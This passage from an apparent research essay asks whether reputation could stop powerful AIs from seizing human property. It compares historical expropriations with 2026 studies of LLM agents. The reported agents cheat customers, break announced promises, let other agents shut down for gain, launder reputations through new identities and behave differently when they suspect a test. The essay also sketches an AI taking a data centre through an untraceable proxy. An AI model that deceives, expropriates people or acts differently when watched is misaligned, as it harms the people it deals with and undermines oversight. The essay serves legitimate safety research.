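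Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. The Tasmanians whom British settlers met in the early 1800s lived in small family bands and had few weapons. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in years of scattered fighting, and the colonial government moved most of the surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died. Some Tasmanians today are descended from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

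The government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, got many of the surviving Tasmanians to leave by travelling from band to band and talking to them. So Assadi goes too far in saying that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But the Tasmanians had no powerful allies, and the settlers wanted their land more than their trade.

In 1830 Britain's colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned the colony's governor that the extinction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave a lasting stain on the British government's character. But Britain kept buying the colony's wool, so the settlers lost nothing they cared about. Murray's disapproval did not raise q in the respect condition, because no buyer acted on it.

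### Producers and idle owners

Assadi's main evidence that seizing property ruins an economy is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. He added that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

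Soviet statistics broadly support his output figures. They put large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level, industry as a whole at just under a third, and agriculture at about 60%. But the fall since 1913 also reflects a world war, two revolutions and a civil war. Confiscation probably did a lot of damage, though we can't tell from these totals how much of the fall it caused.

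When Soviet officials took a peasant's grain, the neighbours who saw it were producers too, and they had good reason to sow less. In 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax and let peasants sell what they had left. The government had overwhelming force, but it retreated because it needed food that it couldn't produce itself.

Humans in Assadi's future would own things but produce nothing, so they would be more like Russia's landlords than its peasants. Russia's landlords had lost their estates by 1918, and the peasants who took over the land already knew how to farm it. But the landlords lost their estates so close to War Communism that we can't use Russia's collapse to measure how much damage robbing idle owners does.

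Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer parallel. Under American occupation, the Japanese government made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to tenants. Everyone in Japan could see this, and the economy grew rapidly over the following decades. The new owners had little reason to fear losing their land next, because the reform took land from people who didn't farm it. Filan made the same distinction between useful owners and others.

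Japan is only one case, and its landlords lost farmland rather than everything they owned, and kept their votes and the protection of the courts. But it shows that a state can take a great deal from idle owners without destroying other people's confidence in property. Assadi would presumably answer that most Japanese farmers didn't expect to become landlords, whereas AIs will expect to become obsolete. If so, Japan's experience makes his argument depend even more on what AIs expect about their own future.

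### From rulers to AIs

If a ruler stole from the merchants and lenders, they could keep the rest of their money and goods at home, out of the ruler's reach. The Cherokee and Tasmanians couldn't do the same, because they couldn't move their land. Most of what humans own, such as land, houses, mines and power stations, is also hard to move.

These cases are not a random sample. If a ruler left merchants alone because he feared a boycott, there was no boycott to record, so the surviving documents may understate how often reputation worked. They may also miss merchants who never travelled because they expected to be robbed. Assadi picked Tasmania as the exception and the Cherokee as a mistake, while people who worry about AI tend to pick the worst conquests. A fair count would have to include the times a strong state could have taken something and didn't, which would be very hard to list.

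Some differences between rulers and AIs favour humans. An AI might lack the hatred that Assadi blames for the worst expropriations. It might also be more patient than a king who expected to die within ten years. News of a theft would reach other AIs in seconds, whereas news of a robbery in Tabriz could take months to reach Genoa. But faster news doesn't make observers more likely to see a theft from someone else as a threat to themselves. The Italians in Bruges, for example, knew how the city treated the Germans but didn't see it as a threat to themselves.

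The most important difference probably favours the AIs. Even the most brutal conquerors needed human soldiers, farmers and tax collectors, because no ruler could replace the whole population with machines. History therefore has no example of an actor for which L was zero, and we can only guess from cases like Tasmania, where the settlers needed almost nothing from the people they dispossessed.

The German merchants' experience suggests that weak parties should organise while they still have something to withhold. But the Germans took 27 years to go from their first boycott of Bruges to one they made work on their own. They had time to learn from failure because Bruges still needed their trade just as much at the end of that period. People dealing with AIs that improve every few months would have much less time, and the AIs would need them less each year.

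## Whether AI agents act on reputation and can carry one

AI agents are language models that take actions as well as answer questions. Researchers can test whether reputation affects an agent's behavior by giving it the same choice twice, once in private and once where others will find out. They can't run this test on historical cases such as Bruges.

### Choices that others will see

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In each trial, a model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two betrayers got 1 each. A player who betrayed a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. In half the trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice. In the other half, it said that the choice was anonymous.

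Publicity raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points in the three models trained to reason before answering, and by about 4 points in the two ordinary chat models. The models responded far more to the other player's reputation than to the effect of publicity on their own. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 points higher with strangers who had a high public score than with those who had a low one, and the chat models' rate was 37 points higher.

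Larger models can respond much more strongly to reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models in a game where one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. Agents alternate between giving and receiving. No pair meets twice, so the receiver can't repay the giver, but it can tell everyone how the giver behaved.

An agent with a good name gives up c in one round and receives b in the next, so each two-round cycle is worth −c + δb to it. Giving is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b and the others refuse to give to agents with a bad name. The four reasoning models never gave without gossip, but gave between 69% and 100% of the time with it. They mostly stopped giving when the game had a known end, as backward induction predicts, and they generally gave more when δ was higher.

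This is good evidence that a model can behave well purely for its reputation. The agents had instructions to pursue their own interests, and the reasoning models were completely selfish when nobody could gossip. The chat models were less consistent. GPT-4o Mini, for example, gave 36% of the time even without gossip.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, however, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents which number was good. A one-bit record may be enough in theory, but only if the agents agree on what each value means.

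### Reputation compared with contracts

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They then measured how much of the possible gain from cooperating the agents achieved:

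| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single encounter | 7% |
| New partners each round, whose records include their past partners' records | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only their own records | 32% |
| The same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts that pay or charge agents for particular actions | 80% |

Full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the single encounter, so the differences come from how the models play. With reputation, they oddly cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with a partner that had no record. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although it should have worked worse. These agents don't seem to have weighed future losses the way the respect condition assumes.

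Zhu and colleagues may have got better results because their agents could explain their judgements in words, while the agents in Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* saw only a list of actions. Zhu and colleagues' game was also expected to last longer, but in *CoopEval* a longer expected game made reputation less effective.

The success of contracts supports Peter Salib's answer to Daniel Filan, that reputation alone would sustain much less trade than enforceable agreements. But in *CoopEval* the game made the payments, so no agent could refuse to pay, whereas a very powerful AI might. Some agents also did much better than others under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the possible gain, more than it would have got if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56%. Tewolde and colleagues think Claude was sometimes too nice.

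### Customers who don't punish cheating

A reputation restrains a strong actor only if observers act on it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets with four sellers and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1. The markets resembled car repair in that each customer had a big or small problem and only the seller knew which. A big repair cost the seller 6 and a small one 2. A customer got 10 if the repair worked and 1.6 for staying out of the market. A dishonest seller could do the small repair and charge for the big one.

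The markets ran for 16 rounds. When the prompt told sellers to maximise their own earnings, they nearly always planned to cheat in this way. From the fourth round on, almost all customers bought from them anyway, apparently because prices had fallen.

Erlei and Meub then gave the sellers fixed names, so that customers could recognise and avoid a cheat. This left the customers worse off. Over the whole game, the four customers together earned 55 with named sellers and 160 with anonymous ones, and they could have earned 102 by staying at home. Names helped when the researchers gave the sellers no particular goal. Customers then earned 184 with names and 103 without, although the sellers still planned a lot of cheating.

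This suggests that q, the chance that observers react, is low. These customers had lost money themselves, whereas observers would have to work out what someone else's loss meant for them. But each customer saw only its own dealings, so no seller had a public reputation to lose. The game also had a known end, which in theory gives a selfish seller no reason to build a good name but doesn't explain why customers kept buying at a loss.

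### Letting another agent shut down

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, gave agents a choice that comes much closer to taking from someone who can't fight back. In their simulation, each agent has a balance of credits and pays 10 a round for its computing. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down for good. Suppose one agent has 20 credits and another has 9. The first agent can choose work that pays it 100 and the other nothing, so the other shuts down. Or it can earn nothing and let the other earn 1 credit, just enough to survive.

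Perrault and Wilder wanted to find out why agents help each other. An agent might help because it cares about the other one or because it expects a later benefit. The researchers kept the choice the same and varied whether future partners would see it. If an agent's behaviour changes with this visibility, the agent was probably acting for the later benefit.

The models tested were GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. When choices were public, GPT 5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other agent's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, but it was no less willing to let the other agent shut down in return for 100 credits. GLM 5.3 also became more generous with credits and tasks, at least towards agents unlike itself, while its decisions about shutdown hardly changed.

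Claude Fable 5.1 usually refused to let the other agent shut down. Publicity made little difference to anything it did, so its restraint seems to have come from something other than reputation. That is better for the weaker party in one way, because the restraint doesn't depend on anyone watching.

The one exception was that Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let the other agent shut down, even in public, if the prompt described that agent as spending its spare credits on video games. Much of what humans do with their property might look just as wasteful to an AI.

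An audience made two of the three models more generous, but it didn't make any of them noticeably more protective of an agent whose survival depended on them. The test was weak because the prompt didn't tell the agents what future partners would do about a bad record, so they had to guess both q and L.

Perrault and Wilder also checked whether the agents' explanations mentioned reputation. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change in behaviour came in responses that mentioned it. For GPT 5.6 Sol they could read only summaries, which barely reflected some of the changes. Asking an AI why it behaved well therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will behave well in private.

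### Who suffers the penalty

A reputation also has to belong to something that lasts. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that present AI agents don't last in the way a reputation requires. An agent consists of a model, its instructions, a memory, some tools and the software that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these and keep the agent's name.

Suppose an agent has a thousand good reviews for handling payments, and its operator switches to a cheaper model overnight. The reviews now describe a model that no longer makes the decisions. Hu and colleagues point out that existing schemes don't prevent this. For example, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, ties each agent's identity to a blockchain address, so the ratings survive even if the operator changes everything behind that address.

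An agent's conduct can also vary widely even when its parts stay the same. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents announce what they would do in a game and then act. GPT-5.2 broke its word 15% of the time in one game and 97% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10% to 99%. Where agents broke their word most, they had usually planned to do so in their private notes.

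Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record in one game would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the others. (A broken announcement wasn't always a betrayal. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off.)

Hu and colleagues also object that an agent may not feel the penalty. People dislike exclusion and remember it, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so exclusion doesn't change them. If an operator tells an agent that it is in disgrace, the agent may write something contrite, but it won't remember this once the operator clears its context. The operator can also replace a disgraced agent with an identical copy within seconds.

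They go too far in treating pain as necessary. The respect condition requires only that the prospect of a later loss affects the agent's current choice. The reasoning models in the gossip study had no bodies and did no lasting learning, but they started giving as soon as they could lose points by refusing. Still, an agent must care about whoever suffers the loss. An agent that will be gone next week and doesn't care about whoever uses its name afterwards has no reason to protect that name.

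The objection is therefore strongest for today's disposable agents and weaker for an AI with its own memory and lasting goals, the kind Guive Assadi has in mind. Hu and colleagues answer that an AI that keeps learning would also keep changing, so its past behavior would predict its future behavior less well.

Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies, but they protect their reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that people stand behind a company and can lose their money, jobs or freedom. Today, an operator can stand behind an agent in the same way. This becomes harder when agents hire other agents in long chains, and impossible if an agent has no owner.

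Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel have proposed one remedy, a company that AIs run and humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so it would have something to lose. Hu and colleagues see some merit in this, but mostly prefer to monitor agents as they act and stop them when they misbehave. They also suggest tying an agent's name to its exact components and resetting its reputation whenever a component changes. That would prevent secret swaps of components, but an honest agent would lose its good reputation with every upgrade.

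### Cashing in a good name

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its name. Customers bring it more business if it has a high rating and a long record. It can earn a fee on that business, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with little or no reputation.

In a simple version, an agent handles business worth B each period. It earns a share f of this in fees, or it can steal a larger share s once. Starting again costs R, and its new position is worth W. If its business is steady, and leaving aside the cost of providing good service, it stays honest when

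f·B/(1−δ) ≥ s·B − R + δ·W.

Suppose B is 1,000, the fee is 5% of B, the agent can steal 60% of B, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Honest fees of 50 a period are then worth 1,000 in total. If starting again is free and customers trust a new name at once, the agent can steal 600 and still earn future fees worth 950 under the new name. Theft is then worth 1,550, so the agent steals. If a new name brings no business at first but later brings as much as the old one, the agent stays honest only if it would have to wait at least 17 periods for that business.

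Customers can create that waiting time only by distrusting newcomers, including the honest ones. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick that when new names are free, no equilibrium does better than one in which every newcomer has to wait to be trusted.

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose by stealing, but also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the temptation to steal grows with reputation. Suppose δ is 0.9, starting again costs 50, and a new name is worth almost nothing. If the agent does 200 of business a period, honesty is worth 100 and theft 70, so it is honest. If it does 1,000, honesty is worth 500 and theft 550, so it steals. Customers who move their money to the agent with the longest clean record may therefore make theft more profitable for it than honesty.

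How much of a reputation survives a theft also matters. If a rating runs from 0 to 1 and the latest dealing has a weight of 10%, one theft lowers a perfect rating only to 0.9, and the agent keeps its long record. Gatta and colleagues show that theft is more attractive in this case than when the thief has to start again from nothing. A market that can't make a bad review count may do better to expel the thief, even if the thief then returns under a new name.

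Deposits can help. In the example with δ at 0.95, suppose the agent must put down 300 and loses it if it steals. Theft then brings in only 300, so a wait of 6 periods is enough to keep the agent honest. But if tying up the money costs the agent 3 a period, the value of honest business falls from 1,000 to 940. A large enough deposit could drive honest agents away.

Someone also has to hold the deposit and be able to keep it from the agent. That is easy if the agent is a small trading program, and much harder if the agent can seize whatever the holder owns.

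A very powerful AI might find it difficult to start again under a new name, because everyone would know who was running its power stations and chip factories. But it might not need to, because it could take the four owners' data centre through a newly created agent that nobody could trace back to it. Observers would then know about the theft but not whom to blame, which lowers q.

### Fake reputations

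Someone who controls many agents can have them trade and leave one another glowing reviews. Hu and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that no useful rating system can be immune to this if it treats all agents alike and lets anyone create more of them. An agent could also earn a genuine record in a few hours by honestly completing thousands of tiny jobs, and then steal from its first big customer.

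Agents have some defense against lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave anything, praised each other and spread false complaints about everybody else. With most models, the ordinary agents still did better than the liars because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But ten thousand liars would be much harder to deal with than two. Personal experience is also little help to an observer that has never met the suspect, which is often the case for observers who have to rely on reputation.

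### Copies that share a reputation

The ease of copying AI agents could also make reputation *more* powerful. If a thousand agents run on the same model, observers may treat a theft by one as a warning about all of them. Hu and colleagues note that most of the AI agents in a 2025 index relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Agents all over the world could then lose some business because of one agent's misconduct, and the model's developer would have a strong reason to prevent such misconduct.

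In the original data-centre example, an AI gains 100 by taking the data centre and expects to lose 95 if observers react with probability 0.5. Suppose the AI is one of 1,000 copies that would all lose as much. If it counts only its own loss, it still takes the data centre. But if it gives 1% weight to the other copies' losses, the expected loss it counts rises to about 1,040, and it leaves the data centre alone.

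Perrault and Wilder's results give some idea of how much copies might care about one another. GPT 5.6 Sol valued another agent's credits as highly as its own if the prompt described that agent as its continuation, as a fork of itself, or as having similar goals. It valued the credits less if the agent had the same model but a different history, which is true of most copies. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every agent's credits as highly as its own, whether or not the agent was a copy.

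However, a shared reputation might not protect owners. Copies that think alike may all decide to take others' property on the same day, which multiplies the gain as well as the loss. Customers would also find it hard to shun a whole family of models if there were only two others to choose from. And the same model's honesty varied so much from game to game in Shi and colleagues' experiments that observers might reasonably conclude that a copy with different instructions is safe to deal with.

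### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these studies gives one agent the power to take from others who can't retaliate, while third parties watch and can withhold something the agent wants. In the gossip study, every agent that receives later becomes a giver. In the repair market, the victims can leave, but nobody else learns what happened to them. Perrault and Wilder's agents can let another agent shut down, but the study doesn't include the future partners who might object.

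A better test would have three parties. A strong agent earns 10 credits a round by trading with an observer. An owner has chips worth 100 credits to the strong agent and can't defend them, complain or leave. The game has a 5% chance of ending after each round. The strong agent should take the chips unless it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that the observer will stop trading with it for good. The researchers could ask it to estimate that chance and compare the estimate with what observers do.

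They would run the game with the theft hidden from an observer and with it visible. If the strong agent took chips equally often in both, reputation wouldn't be restraining it. They would also vary whether the owner was a human or an AI, and how likely the observer was to end up defenceless later, with its own chips within the strong agent's reach.

Assadi's argument implies that observers who expect to become defenceless will stop trading with a strong agent that robs someone, even when the victim is human. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably expect these observers to object if the agent robbed an AI but to keep trading if it robbed a human. The observers' choices matter at least as much as the strong agent's, because a strong agent that overestimates q may discover its mistake.

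The researchers would have to repeat all this with many different prompts, because the wording can change how models behave. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding models that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. One reasoning model then cooperated with generous partners 80 points more than with exploitative ones, up from 53. In Erlei and Meub's market, sellers rarely did too small a repair when the prompt told them to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer.

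Even a single word in the prompt can change an agent's choice. GPT 5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this earned 10,000 credits for an agent that the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never did when the prompt called the same agent a "fork".

Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models don't have settled dispositions in such matters. They expect developers to train firmer ones into later models, which will need to work for long periods among agents with conflicting goals. Results from current models may therefore be a poor guide to how later ones will behave, in either direction.

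Agents may also realise they are in an experiment. GLM 5.3 mentioned this possibility in 19% of its ordinary responses and 27% of those where its choices were public. An agent that suspects a test may assume the researchers are watching even when told its choices are private. Comparing its private and public choices would then understate how much an audience affects it.
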